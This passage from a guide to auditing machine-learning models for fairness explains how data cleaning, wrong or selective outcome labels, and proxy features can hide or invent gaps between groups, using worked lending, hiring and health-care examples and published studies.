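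The smaller gap is real if the lender's system also fills blanks with the overall average, because applicants with incomplete files will then get the decisions the audit measured. If the system instead treats a blank as zero or passes the file to a clerk, the audit measures decisions that these applicants will not receive. The tester should therefore fill blanks exactly as the deployed system does.

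Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022), in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, deleted 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in randomly chosen columns of three datasets and compared nine ways of filling them in. The choice of method significantly affected all five of their fairness metrics, while the share of missing values mattered much less. The effect of each method depended on the type of model, so they could not recommend one method for every case.

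Caton and colleagues hope that their findings are a worst case, since gaps in real data have more structure than random ones. That seems optimistic, because if one group has most of the gaps, it also gets most of the imputed values. *Adapting fairness interventions to missing values* warns that a model trained on imputed data performs worse, especially for groups with more missing data.

Bhatti and colleagues tried more realistic patterns of missing data, including one in which disadvantaged groups had more missing values. They compared deletion with three kinds of imputation, and deletion gave the smallest gaps between groups on average. Even if a developer deletes incomplete records from the training data for this reason, a small gap is evidence of equal treatment only if people with incomplete records are still in the test data.

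### Outliers, suspect labels and duplicates

An outlier is a value far from the others in its column. One common rule takes the range that covers the middle half of the values and flags anything more than one and a half times the width of that range below or above it. Suppose the middle half of applicants work between 38 and 42 hours a week. The range is four hours wide, so the rule flags everyone who works less than 32 hours or more than 48. If the repair replaces flagged values with the average, someone who works 20 hours appears in the data as working about 39. Where more women than men work part-time, this repair falsifies more women's records than men's, and the tester no longer learns how the model treats part-time workers.

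Automatic label repair is even riskier in an audit set. A widely used tool, cleanlab, flags records whose labels conflict with a model's predictions. In the first loan example, the lender's model refused 24 of group B's 120 creditworthy applicants. A detector trained on similar data may also score those applicants low and treat the label "creditworthy" as the mistake. If the tester lets it flip 12 of those labels, the gap in true positive rates almost disappears, as it did when a deletion rule removed 12 of the applicants. Real label errors do distort an audit, but correcting them requires evidence that doesn't come from a similar model.

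Merging duplicate records can change a gap between groups even if every merge is correct. In an example from *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (Tae, Roh and colleagues, 2019), one of three men and two of three women have the favourable label, so the favourable shares are 33% and 67%. The two men without it, Joe and Joseph, are the same person. Merging their records raises the men's share to the correct figure of 50%, which halves the gap. If Joe and Joseph were two people, the same merge would remove a man with an unfavourable label and make men look better off than they are.

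### Filtering images with a face detector

Curators also delete records from image datasets. Suppose a curator gathers 1,000 photographs of each group and keeps only those in which a face detector finds a face, leaving 950 of group A and 800 of group B. The system under test correctly identifies 90% of the people in the remaining photographs, whichever group they belong to, but only half of those in the rejected ones, which are darker or show the face at an angle.

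| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 880/1,000 = 88% | 820/1,000 = 82% | 6 points |
| Photographs that pass the filter | 855/950 = 90% | 720/800 = 90% | 0 points |

The filter hides the gap because the detector and the system under test perform poorly on the same photographs. The FHIBE results for the face detector MTCNN showed that a difference like this between groups is realistic. If the dataset is meant to contain only pictures of faces, a person should look through the rejected photographs and put back those that show a face.

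Other filters use a quality score, for example for sharpness. *Data valuation* methods score records by how much they contribute to a model's performance, so that a curator can keep the most valuable ones. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) reports that the effect on the representation of groups depends on the scoring method, on how the curator filled in missing values beforehand, and on whether the curator removes high- or low-value records. There is thus no general rule about which group such a filter will thin out, and the curator has to count. (Developers who filter web text for language models face the same problem.)

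### A large test of automated cleaning

Most experiments on data errors and fairness use clean datasets with artificial errors added. *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024) instead examines the errors already present in five datasets often used in fairness research.

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Protected attributes |
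|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 48,844 | income above $50,000 | sex, race |
| folk | 378,817 | income above $50,000 (California, 2018) | sex, race |
| credit | 150,000 | good credit | age |
| german | 1,000 | good credit | sex, age |
| heart | 70,000 | heart disease, to decide who gets priority care | sex, age |

They first ran error detectors to see which groups' records contained more errors. Missing values were more frequent in the disadvantaged group in four of six combinations of dataset and attribute. Which group had more outliers depended on the detector. Suspected label errors were more often concentrated in the privileged group. Some of the flags are hard to believe, since the detectors marked as many as 51% of a group's records as faulty.

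Guha and colleagues then compared two pipelines for each combination of dataset, error type, repair and type of model. They trained and tested one model on "dirty" data and another on repaired data. They filled missing values with averages, most common values or a dummy value. They replaced outliers with the column's mean, median or most common value, and flipped suspect labels. They used 20 random splits of the data and five training runs on each, which produced 100 models per combination and 26,400 in total.

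Most models cannot handle missing values, so even the "dirty" pipeline deleted incomplete records from the training data and filled in the missing values in the test data. The repaired pipeline filled in the missing values in both. For label errors, Guha and colleagues flipped labels only in the training data. The experiment therefore shows how cleaning changes the models that developers build. It does not measure how much of a disparity is hidden by deleting records from an audit set.

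The table shows how often repairs significantly narrowed or widened the gap between groups. In the remaining cases, the gap did not change significantly. "One attribute" comparisons are between groups such as men and women, and "intersectional" comparisons are between groups such as White men and Black women.

| Repair and fairness metric | One attribute: narrowed | One attribute: widened | Intersectional: narrowed | Intersectional: widened |
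|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values, equal opportunity | 14.8% | 37% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| Missing values, predictive parity | 30.6% | 22.2% | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Missing values, demographic parity | 24.1% | 36.1% | 22.2% | 38.9% |
| Label errors, predictive parity | 33.3% | 47.6% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Repairing missing values reduced accuracy in only 13% of cases, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have approved it. But for groups defined by a single attribute, the gap in true positive rates widened more than twice as often as it narrowed. The gap in precision narrowed more often than it widened.

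Outlier repair reduced accuracy in nearly half of all cases. For groups defined by one attribute, it widened the gap in true positive rates in 48.7% of cases and narrowed it in 3.7%. Guha and colleagues attribute these results to the many valid records that the detectors wrongly flagged. Only predictive parity for intersectional groups improved slightly more often than it worsened (21.3% of cases against 16.7%).

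Flipping suspect labels in the training data had the strongest effects. It raised accuracy in over 60% of cases, and it narrowed the gap in true positive rates in 81% of single-attribute comparisons and all intersectional ones. But it widened the gap in selection rates more than 75% of the time and usually made precision less equal. Whether this repair helps or harms fairness therefore depends on which metric the tester reports.

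The results for missing values also change with the choice of groups. Repair tended to worsen equal opportunity for groups defined by one attribute but had a slight tendency to improve it for intersectional groups. Part of this reversal may arise because the intersectional tests leave out the credit dataset and everyone who is privileged on one attribute and disadvantaged on the other, such as White women and Black men. Still, a developer who compares only men with women could reach the opposite conclusion about the same repair from one who compares only White men with Black women.

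These percentages count combinations of datasets, models and repairs. They do not measure how large the changes were, and a statistically significant change can be small.

Guha and colleagues defined 60 cases by dataset, attribute, error type and metric. At least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse in 53 of them, and at least one improved it in 30, but a method improved both fairness and accuracy in only 17. For missing categories, the dummy value did best, with improvements in 35 cases against 18 for the alternative. One reason is that a blank can be informative. In the folk data, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them, so filling in the most common occupation would record a job they never had. A developer who picks the best of many methods on one test set should confirm the choice on fresh data, because that method may have done best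 by chance.

### Errors that the detectors may miss

Guha and colleagues warn against concluding from the first part of the study that, apart from missing values, minorities' records are no worse than anyone else's. Missing values, the only type of error for which they found a clear disadvantage, are easy to detect with certainty. Detectors for outliers and wrong labels have to learn what normal records look like, mostly from the majority, so they may recognise the mistakes typical of majority records and miss those peculiar to a minority.

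A form with only one box for a surname may garble the names of people who have two, which could attach someone else's debts to an applicant's file. An outlier detector that checks only numbers such as income and age will not flag the error.

Nobody can check how often this happens in the five datasets, because no verified version of them exists. Their publishers usually remove names to protect privacy, so researchers cannot trace a suspicious record to a person or compare it with a bank statement. Researchers may therefore have found few differences in data quality either because errors are spread evenly across groups or because the detectors miss a larger share of errors in some groups. A lender auditing its own model can check by telephoning a random sample of applicants from each group and asking whether their records are right.

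### The case for improving data

Correcting bad data can still remove a cause of a disparity before it reaches the model. In their review of 79 papers, 38 of them surveys, Deck and colleagues argue for working on data instead of on models. The usual alternative is to force a model to satisfy a fairness metric during training, or to adjust its decisions afterwards. Adjusting outcomes this way can conflict with non-discrimination law, and developers resist it because they fear losing accuracy.

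The most common technique in the review's 41 primary studies is removing records that are of low quality or seem to introduce bias, which 23 studies do. Thirteen improve labels, and only seven remove unhelpful features such as proxies.

Developers can also combine cleaning with methods designed for fairness. Tae and colleagues used it with *reweighting*, which gives some training examples more influence so that the favourable label is equally common in each group. The order of the two steps matters, as their example of John, Joe and Joseph shows. Before the merge, John needs a weight of 4 to bring the men's favourable share up to the women's 67%. If the developer then merges Joe and Joseph into one record, the men's share rises to 4/5, or 80%, and the weights now favour men.

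Tae and colleagues tested this on census data after adding duplicates and deliberately misleading records. They measured fairness as the ratio of the two sexes' selection rates, where 1 means the rates are equal.

| Treatment of the training data | Accuracy | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0.05 |
| Reweighting only | 73% | 0.40 |
| Reweighting, then cleaning | 79% | 0.38 |
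| Cleaning, then reweighting | 78% | 0.68 |

On a second dataset, about German borrowers, the order made much less difference because the groups were already fairly equal. Both tests used planted errors, so the size of the gains may differ on ordinary data. A method by Wang and Singh, which Bhatti and colleagues summarise, uses weights to deal with missing values. It barely changed fairness when values were missing completely at random, and helped most when they were missing not at random, which is also when plain deletion is most misleading.

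### Human judgement in cleaning

People usually decide which flags to accept, which blanks to fill and which records to merge. AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026), in *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, gave 51 people, most of them in technical jobs, short cleaning tasks with made-up records modelled on the Canadian census.

Many participants mistook unusual records for errors. The data included valid but unexpected combinations, such as a woman who manages construction work in the Yukon and earns $120,000, and 31 of the 51 participants flagged at least one such record and were confident in doing so. In another task, 29 flagged correct entries only because of their format, such as an income written as 61000 without a dollar sign. Cleaners who behave like this on an audit set would remove the people whom a model trained on typical cases is most likely to misjudge.

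Participants also saw records for Li Wei, an HR manager who earns $72,000, and Wei Li, a people operations lead who earns $71,000. The researchers meant these to describe two different people, but 24 participants judged that they described the same person. This result can't show that cleaners wrongly merge Chinese people's records more often than others', because the two jobs are nearly the same and the experiment had no comparable pair with, for example, English names.

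Cautious cleaning can also cause problems. Thirty-four participants left the income field blank for a volunteer with no recorded income, although zero was a plausible answer. The blank is harmless by itself, but if a colleague later deletes all incomplete records, the test will no longer include that volunteer.

Advice from an expert influenced people more than advice from a machine. Of the 46 who changed a decision after seeing an expert's flags, 31 moved towards the expert's view. Only five of the 51 adopted an implausible automated suggestion about a teacher's education. Senior staff did no better than juniors, though the subgroups were small. AbdElazim and colleagues did not measure whether such decisions change a model's results for different groups, and they name this as the next step.

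### Scoring the raw and the cleaned data

A tester can't avoid cleaning, but can make its effects visible.

1. **Keep a raw copy.** Save the data as they arrived, before anyone edits them, and write every cleaning rule as a script that someone else can rerun. Scripts need checking as well: Guha and colleagues found a bug in CleanML, the published software they built on, that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method.
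2. **Log every change by group.** For each rule, count the records it deletes or alters in each group, and split the counts by outcome label and by the model's decision. In the example at the start of this section, the deletion rule removes nobody from group A and 40% of the creditworthy people in group B. It removes 31% of those whom the model approved and 73% of those it refused, which is a clear warning.
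3. **Score both versions.** Run the same model on the raw and the cleaned data, with blanks filled in as the deployed system would fill them, and report both gaps. If they differ, find the rule responsible by applying the rules one at a time, and read a sample of the records it removed.

If some raw records are too damaged to score, the tester can still calculate limits. If the model could not process any of the 80 incomplete records in group B, the group's true positive rate would lie between 54% (108/200), if the model would have refused them all, and 94% (188/200), if it would have approved them all. Group A's rate is 90%, so group B could have anything from a 36-point disadvantage to a 4-point advantage. A range this wide is awkward to publish, but reporting a gap of zero would be far more misleading.

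*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is a company audit of software that helps decide whether a health insurer will cover a treatment. Some patients' demographic details were missing, so the auditors calculated adjusted differences in error rates both with these patients in an "Unknown" category and without them. The main conclusions stayed the same, but excluding these patients made the estimates for race so uncertain that the auditors call those comparisons less conclusive.

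## Checking whether the recorded outcomes are right

A clean audit set can still contain wrong outcome labels. Every fairness metric above except demographic parity relies on these labels, so a wrong label can make the test count a correct decision as an error or a wrong decision as correct.

Outcome labels can fail in four ways:

- *Random label error*: mistakes that affect everyone alike, as when a clerk ticks the wrong box.
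- *Label bias*: errors that are more common, or run in a different direction, for some groups, as when supervisors underrate women's work.
- *A wrong target*: the label is accurate but measures something other than what the decision is about, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of their health.
- *Selective labels*: the outcome is known only for people whom someone selected, such as repayment for applicants who got a loan.

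(Some papers also use "label bias" for a wrong target, or call the stand-in a "proxy label", which is unrelated to proxies for race or sex.)

### A false alarm and a missed gap

Suppose an employer's model screens 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups it accepts 80 of the qualified applicants and 10 of the unqualified ones, so it is equally accurate for both. The labels for group A are right, but 20 of group B's qualified applicants are recorded as unqualified. These labelling errors are unrelated to the model's decisions, so the model accepts 80% of these 20 people, or 16.

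| Group B, first case | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as qualified | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Recorded as unqualified | 26 | 94 | 120 |

Group B's measured false positive rate is 26 out of 120, or 21.7%, against 10% in group A. Its measured true positive rate is still correct, at 64 out of 80, or 80%. The gap in false positive rates is a false alarm, and if the employer responds by raising the threshold for group B, the model will reject more of that group's qualified applicants.

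Now suppose the model accepts all 100 qualified applicants in group A but only 80 of the 100 in group B, and the 20 it rejects are the ones wrongly recorded as unqualified. It again accepts 10 unqualified applicants from each group.

| Group B, second case | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as qualified | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Recorded as unqualified | 10 | 110 | 120 |

Both groups now have a measured true positive rate of 100%, which hides a real gap of 20 points. Group B's false positive rate looks slightly better than group A's (8.3% against 10%). Only the selection rates, which don't depend on the labels, still show group B doing worse (45% against 55%).

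A tester should expect the second case when the audit labels come from the same source as the training labels, because a model that learns from biased labels tends to reject the people those labels underrate. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. The group's true positive rate fell consistently across datasets, and the changed labels affected fairness much more than having too few members of the group in the training data did.

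### Random errors and small groups

Random label errors can create a gap between groups even if they are equally common in both. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each group, and one label in ten is wrong. Half of group A is qualified, and 30% of group B is.

Of 1,000 people in group A, 500 are recorded as qualified, but 50 of them are not actually qualified. The model accepts 360 of the 450 qualified people and 5 of the other 50, so its measured true positive rate is 73%. In group B, 340 people are recorded as qualified, but 70 of them are not actually qualified. The model accepts 216 of the 270 qualified people and 7 of the other 70, so its measured rate is 66%. The seven-point gap comes entirely from the labels, because in both groups the model accepts 80% of the people correctly recorded as qualified and 10% of those wrongly recorded as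 qualified.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, tested how much random label errors distort an audit. They kept each model fixed and randomly flipped between 0 and 30% of the test labels. At each error rate, they measured the *calibration error*, the typical distance between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, for the largest and smallest groups. It changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group in every dataset. In one income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. Real datasets can have error rates this high. Adebayo and colleagues cite a check of 1,000 samples from Google's Emotions dataset that found 30% mislabelled.

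When training labels were flipped and test labels were left unchanged, even 5% of wrong labels significantly changed the results for small groups, perhaps because a model has fewer correct examples of these groups to learn from. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels mainly protected the larger group. In an image dataset with a 30% minority group, the majority's calibration stayed stable until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, while the minority's was sensitive even to low error rates.

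These figures are percentage changes, which look large for any group that starts out well calibrated. They show that results for small groups are less stable, but not that those groups end up with worse predictions.

### Ranking labels by their influence

Checking every training label by hand is expensive, so Adebayo and colleagues developed a way to choose which ones to check first. They ask how much a group's calibration error on the test set would change if one training record had a different label. Retraining the model once per record would answer this, but would take far too long. They use an approximation instead:

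influence of record z ≈ −∇θD · H⁻¹ · ∇y∇θℓ(z)

The last factor measures how changing the record's label y changes the record's effect on the model's parameters θ during training. Here ℓ is the loss, which training minimises. H⁻¹, which comes from the curvature of the loss, converts this change into the shift in parameters that retraining would produce. The first factor measures how much that shift changes D, the chosen disparity measure for the group. The developer sorts the records by the result and gives the top ones to an expert.

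To test the method, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels and counted how many of the 50 top-ranked records had flipped labels. Their ranking did 10–40% better than the alternatives, such as picking the records the model fits worst. In another experiment, they flipped 20% of the labels, automatically reversed the labels of the top-ranked 20% of records, and briefly trained the model further. Calibration improved for every group, and it improved most for the smallest group.

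The method has several limits:

- The mathematics assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which logistic regression can satisfy but deep neural networks do not.
- The planted errors were random, whereas label bias follows a pattern that a model can learn.
- In the relabelling experiment, the number of corrected records matched the number of planted errors, which a developer would not know.
- The ranking treats the test labels as correct. If they share the bias of the training labels, it may flag the training records that are right.

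### Predicting health costs instead of health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The paper did not name the product, but *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, identifies the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

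The software gives each patient a risk score based on data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th. The programme is meant for people with complex health needs, but the developer trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

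Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

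The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive and treat Black patients. The cost labels were correct, so a tester could have checked every bill without finding an error.

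They ran a simulation to measure the effect on access to the programme. Whenever a White patient just above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, and they continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among the patients chosen automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the figure comes from the swaps, which used each patient's race and actual health. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on different labels, the change was smaller, though still large:

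| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, even though all three labels are defensible and the three models predict each other's outcomes fairly well. Doctors corrected little of the original bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

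The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Counting chronic conditions has a similar weakness to counting costs, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the real gap in health is larger than the study found.

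Ragnedda and Ruiu are right more broadly that an audit can certify the wrong objective if it starts after an institution has chosen the target. They want auditors to record who chose the target, which alternatives the institution considered, and why the measured quantity represents the real goal.

### When extra information makes predictions worse

Developers cannot always obtain a better label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that removing features can help in such cases, contrary to the usual advice to give a model all the available information.

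The main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have equally long arrest records but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there detect a larger share of offences. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but may still be more likely to be arrested. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input therefore raises the person's score when it should lower it.

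The general rule is to leave out a feature if, with the other features held constant, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Using a synthetic version of the health-cost data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 features and one without past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

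However, applying the rule requires knowing how a feature relates to the true outcome, which the data usually don't show. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore suggest collecting the true outcome for a small part of the population, even if that yields too little data to train a model.

### Arrests and offences

Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. US courts use risk scores such as COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another offence, but researchers can check only whether the police arrested the person again. For violent crimes, limited evidence suggests that policing is not a major source of racial differences in arrests. For drug crimes, policing clearly contributes to these differences. In surveys, White people are at least as likely as Black people to report using or selling drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

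Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how many unrecorded offences would be enough to change the conclusion about the fairness of such a score. In this kind of test, called a *sensitivity analysis*, the tester assumes a certain amount of error and works out which results are still possible. For simplicity, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that all "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being arrested, were White.

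The same method works for the hiring example. Suppose h qualified people in group B are recorded as unqualified, but nobody knows which ones. The extreme results occur when the model accepted all of them or none of them:

- The true positive rate lies between 64/(80 + h) and (64 + h)/(80 + h) in the first case.
- The false positive rate lies between (26 − h)/(120 − h) and 26/(120 − h).

The table gives the ranges for h = 20. In the second case, the model accepted only 10 of the people recorded as unqualified, so it accepted at most 10 of the 20.

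| | Group B, measured | Group B, possible range | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, true positive rate | 80% | 64–84% | 80% |
| First case, false positive rate | 21.7% | 6–26% | 10% |
| Second case, true positive rate | 100% | 80–90% | 100% |
| Second case, false positive rate | 8.3% | 0–10% | 10% |

In the first case, the ranges show that the alarm may be false. In the second, they reveal a gap, because group B's true positive rate is at least 10 points lower than group A's wherever the 20 errors are.

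Fogliato and colleagues applied this to the public dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Critics replied that the scores were calibrated for both groups, and some argued that the difference in errors merely reflected different rates of rearrest.

To test that argument, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that 12% of White defendants were hidden recidivists, people whose reoffending was not recorded. This makes the true reoffending rates of the two groups equal. In most possible scenarios, the disparities between the groups grew instead of disappearing. COMPAS's apparent calibration also depended on there being few hidden recidivists. If 7% of White defendants were hidden recidivists, COMPAS would fail a standard calibration test whatever their scores. It would fail another test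 with just 20 hidden recidivists if they all scored 8 out of 10.

Errors in the recorded outcomes can also make a model look more biased than it is. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. That discrepancy would disappear if 6.9% of the White people who reoffended had escaped arrest.

These are extreme arrangements of the errors, and most are unlikely. Fogliato and colleagues note that studies in which people report their own offences could help rule some out.

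### Sensitivity analysis for any metric

Fogliato and colleagues had to derive a formula for each metric by hand. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated the work. Their method has three steps:

1. The tester draws a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, showing how the recorded data differ from the data the tester would like to have.
2. The tester sets a limit on the error, such as "at most 5% of outcome labels are wrong", and adds anything else that is known.
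3. A program searches all the situations that fit the graph, the limit and the observed counts, and returns the lowest and highest possible values of the metric.

The method needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction. It also covers people missing from the data, and decisions by the lender that affect the outcome. For example, if a lender charges group B higher interest, more members of that group will default, and the labels will accurately record a difference that the lender helped to cause.

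Fawkes and colleagues looked for these three problems in 14 datasets often used in fairness research. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three. They then trained models to satisfy various fairness metrics on these datasets and calculated how unfair the models could really be. On census income data, if up to 5% of the labels were wrong and 5% of the population was missing, a model trained to satisfy equalised odds could violate it by the maximum possible amount.

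Demographic parity was the most robust metric because it does not use recorded outcomes. Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates were more fragile. Equalised odds, which takes the worse of the two, was more fragile than either, and predictive parity was the most fragile. These results describe the worst case, so they do not show that typical audits are this wrong. Demographic parity still has the weaknesses described earlier, but it can serve as a warning sign, as in the second hiring case.

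Adding assumptions narrows the range. In the first hiring case, all errors turned "qualified" into "unqualified" and were unrelated to the model's decisions. Fawkes and colleagues prove that under these conditions the measured true positive rate is exactly right, however many errors there are. In the second case, the errors coincided with the model's rejections, so assuming they were unrelated would have led testers to accept the incorrect figure of 100%. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise testers to start with as few assumptions as possible and then check which ones affect the result.

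### When only selected people have outcomes

Lenders learn who repays only among the applicants they approve, just as courts learn who reoffends on bail only among the people they release. Suppose a lender tests a new model on 200 past applicants from group B. It had approved 100 of them, and 80 repaid. The new model approves 72 of those 80, an apparent true positive rate of 90%. It also approves 20 of the 100 applicants the lender turned down, whose outcomes are unknown.

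If all of the 80 and none of the 20 would have repaid, the true positive rate is 72 out of 160, or 45%. If all of the 20 and none of the 80 would have repaid, it is 92 out of 100, or 92%. If the lender has evidence that at most half of the people it turned down would have repaid, the lower limit rises to 72 out of 130, or 55%.

The simplest approach is to use only the people with known outcomes, which gives the 90% here, but this is often misleading. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that it can overstate accuracy where accuracy matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. The paper gives two ways to estimate the best achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy. One assumes labels are missing at random, and the other drops this assumption and calculates the range of results that fit the data.

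A tester can also use a second model to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how to use such predictions to limit the true disparity. Relying on these predictions is risky if the second model was trained only on people the lender accepted, because those it rejected may differ in ways the features don't show.

The same paper distinguishes outcomes that exist but are unknown from outcomes that never happen. A patient who hasn't been tested for cancer either has it or does not, and a later test could show which. An applicant who never got a loan neither repaid nor defaulted, so any label for that person is a guess about what would have happened.

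### Which faults relabelling can fix

| Fault | Can relabelling fix it? | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random label error | Yes | A second check of the records, especially in small groups |
| Label bias | Only with independent evidence | Assessors who don't rely on the original judgement and can't see the model's decision |
| Wrong target | No | A different outcome, such as illness instead of cost |
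| Selective labels | No | Outcomes for people who were not selected |

Automatic relabelling is least reliable for label bias. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) tested six methods in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*. The method that reduced discrimination most also made predictions less accurate.

Software can suggest which labels may be wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) presents an audit for datasets in which annotators outline objects in images. The audit doesn't need correct outlines for comparison. In a dataset called IMA++, it estimated that 13.9% of the labels were wrong for one group and 27.2% for another, whose outlines tended to be too small. The paper treats these figures as signs of possible bias, not as true error rates. The method works only if the errors can be distinguished from the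 real pattern in the images, so it could miss a mistake that annotators make consistently. A small set of carefully checked labels provides direct confirmation.

A lender can address selective labels by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. This costs money, and a court could hardly release a random sample of defendants it considers dangerous. A lender can more cheaply check whether refused applicants repaid similar loans elsewhere, but this covers only those who got one.

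### Reporting a range

If the tester cannot correct the labels, the report should give a range beside each measured rate and state the assumption behind it. For the first hiring case, it could read: "The measured false positive rate is 10% in group A and 21.7% in group B. If up to 20 qualified people in group B are recorded as unqualified, group B's true rate is between 6% and 26%."

It also helps to state how much error would overturn the result. If 16 of the 26 accepted people recorded as unqualified were in fact qualified, group B's false positive rate would be 10 out of 104, or 9.6%, slightly below group A's. Readers who know how the employer produced the labels can then judge whether 16 such errors are plausible.

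A range is only as reliable as the assumed number of errors, so the tester should estimate that number by checking a random sample. Suppose new assessors examine a random 60 of the 120 people in group B who are recorded as unqualified. In both hiring cases, they would find about ten who are qualified. In the first case, the model accepted about eight of those ten, which suggests that the apparent gap was a false alarm. In the second, it rejected all ten, which reveals a gap that the recorded outcomes had hidden.

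## Looking for stand-ins for race, sex and age in the data

Many organisations delete race, sex and age from the features their models use, hoping that a model cannot discriminate on attributes it isn't given. This fails when other features are *proxies*, which carry information about a protected attribute, alone or in combination.

### Deleting the race column

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in district 1, and everyone else lives in district 2. The lender deletes the race column, and its model approves everyone in district 1 and nobody in district 2.

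| | District 1 (approved) | District 2 (refused) | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Group B | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The selection rates differ by 60 points, although the model's data contain no race column.

If the lender also deletes race from the audit set, the tester can't fill in this table. They see only that the model approves 1,000 of 2,000 applicants, and would have to infer group labels from surnames and addresses, with the errors described earlier. The lender should instead keep the group labels in a separate file that the model never reads, and match them to the decisions when testing the model.

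Deleting the district as well may not help, because other features can carry the same information. For example, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Dialect in written text can also signal race.

### Checking features one at a time, then together

A tester can look for proxies in three steps:

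1. Correlate each feature with the protected attribute.
2. Train a model to predict the attribute from all the features together.
3. Test whether the deployed model's decisions depend on that information.

Correlating single features would catch the district, but it misses features that reveal the group only in combination. Suppose 400 applicants live in the north or south of a city and use one of two banks:

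| | Bank P | Bank Q |
|---|---|---|
| North | 90 from A, 10 from B | 10 from A, 90 from B |
| South | 10 from A, 90 from B | 90 from A, 10 from B |

Each half of the city and each bank has 100 people from each group, so neither feature alone is correlated with group membership. But anyone who knows both can guess the group correctly for 360 of the 400 people.

Features that each predict group membership weakly can also predict it well together. Suppose a file has 25 yes-or-no features, each true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and independent of one another within each group. If the groups are equally large, guessing from one feature is right 60% of the time, and guessing from the majority of the 25 is right about 85% of the time. Each feature's correlation with the group is only 0.2, so a tester who removes features with correlations above 0.3 would keep them all.

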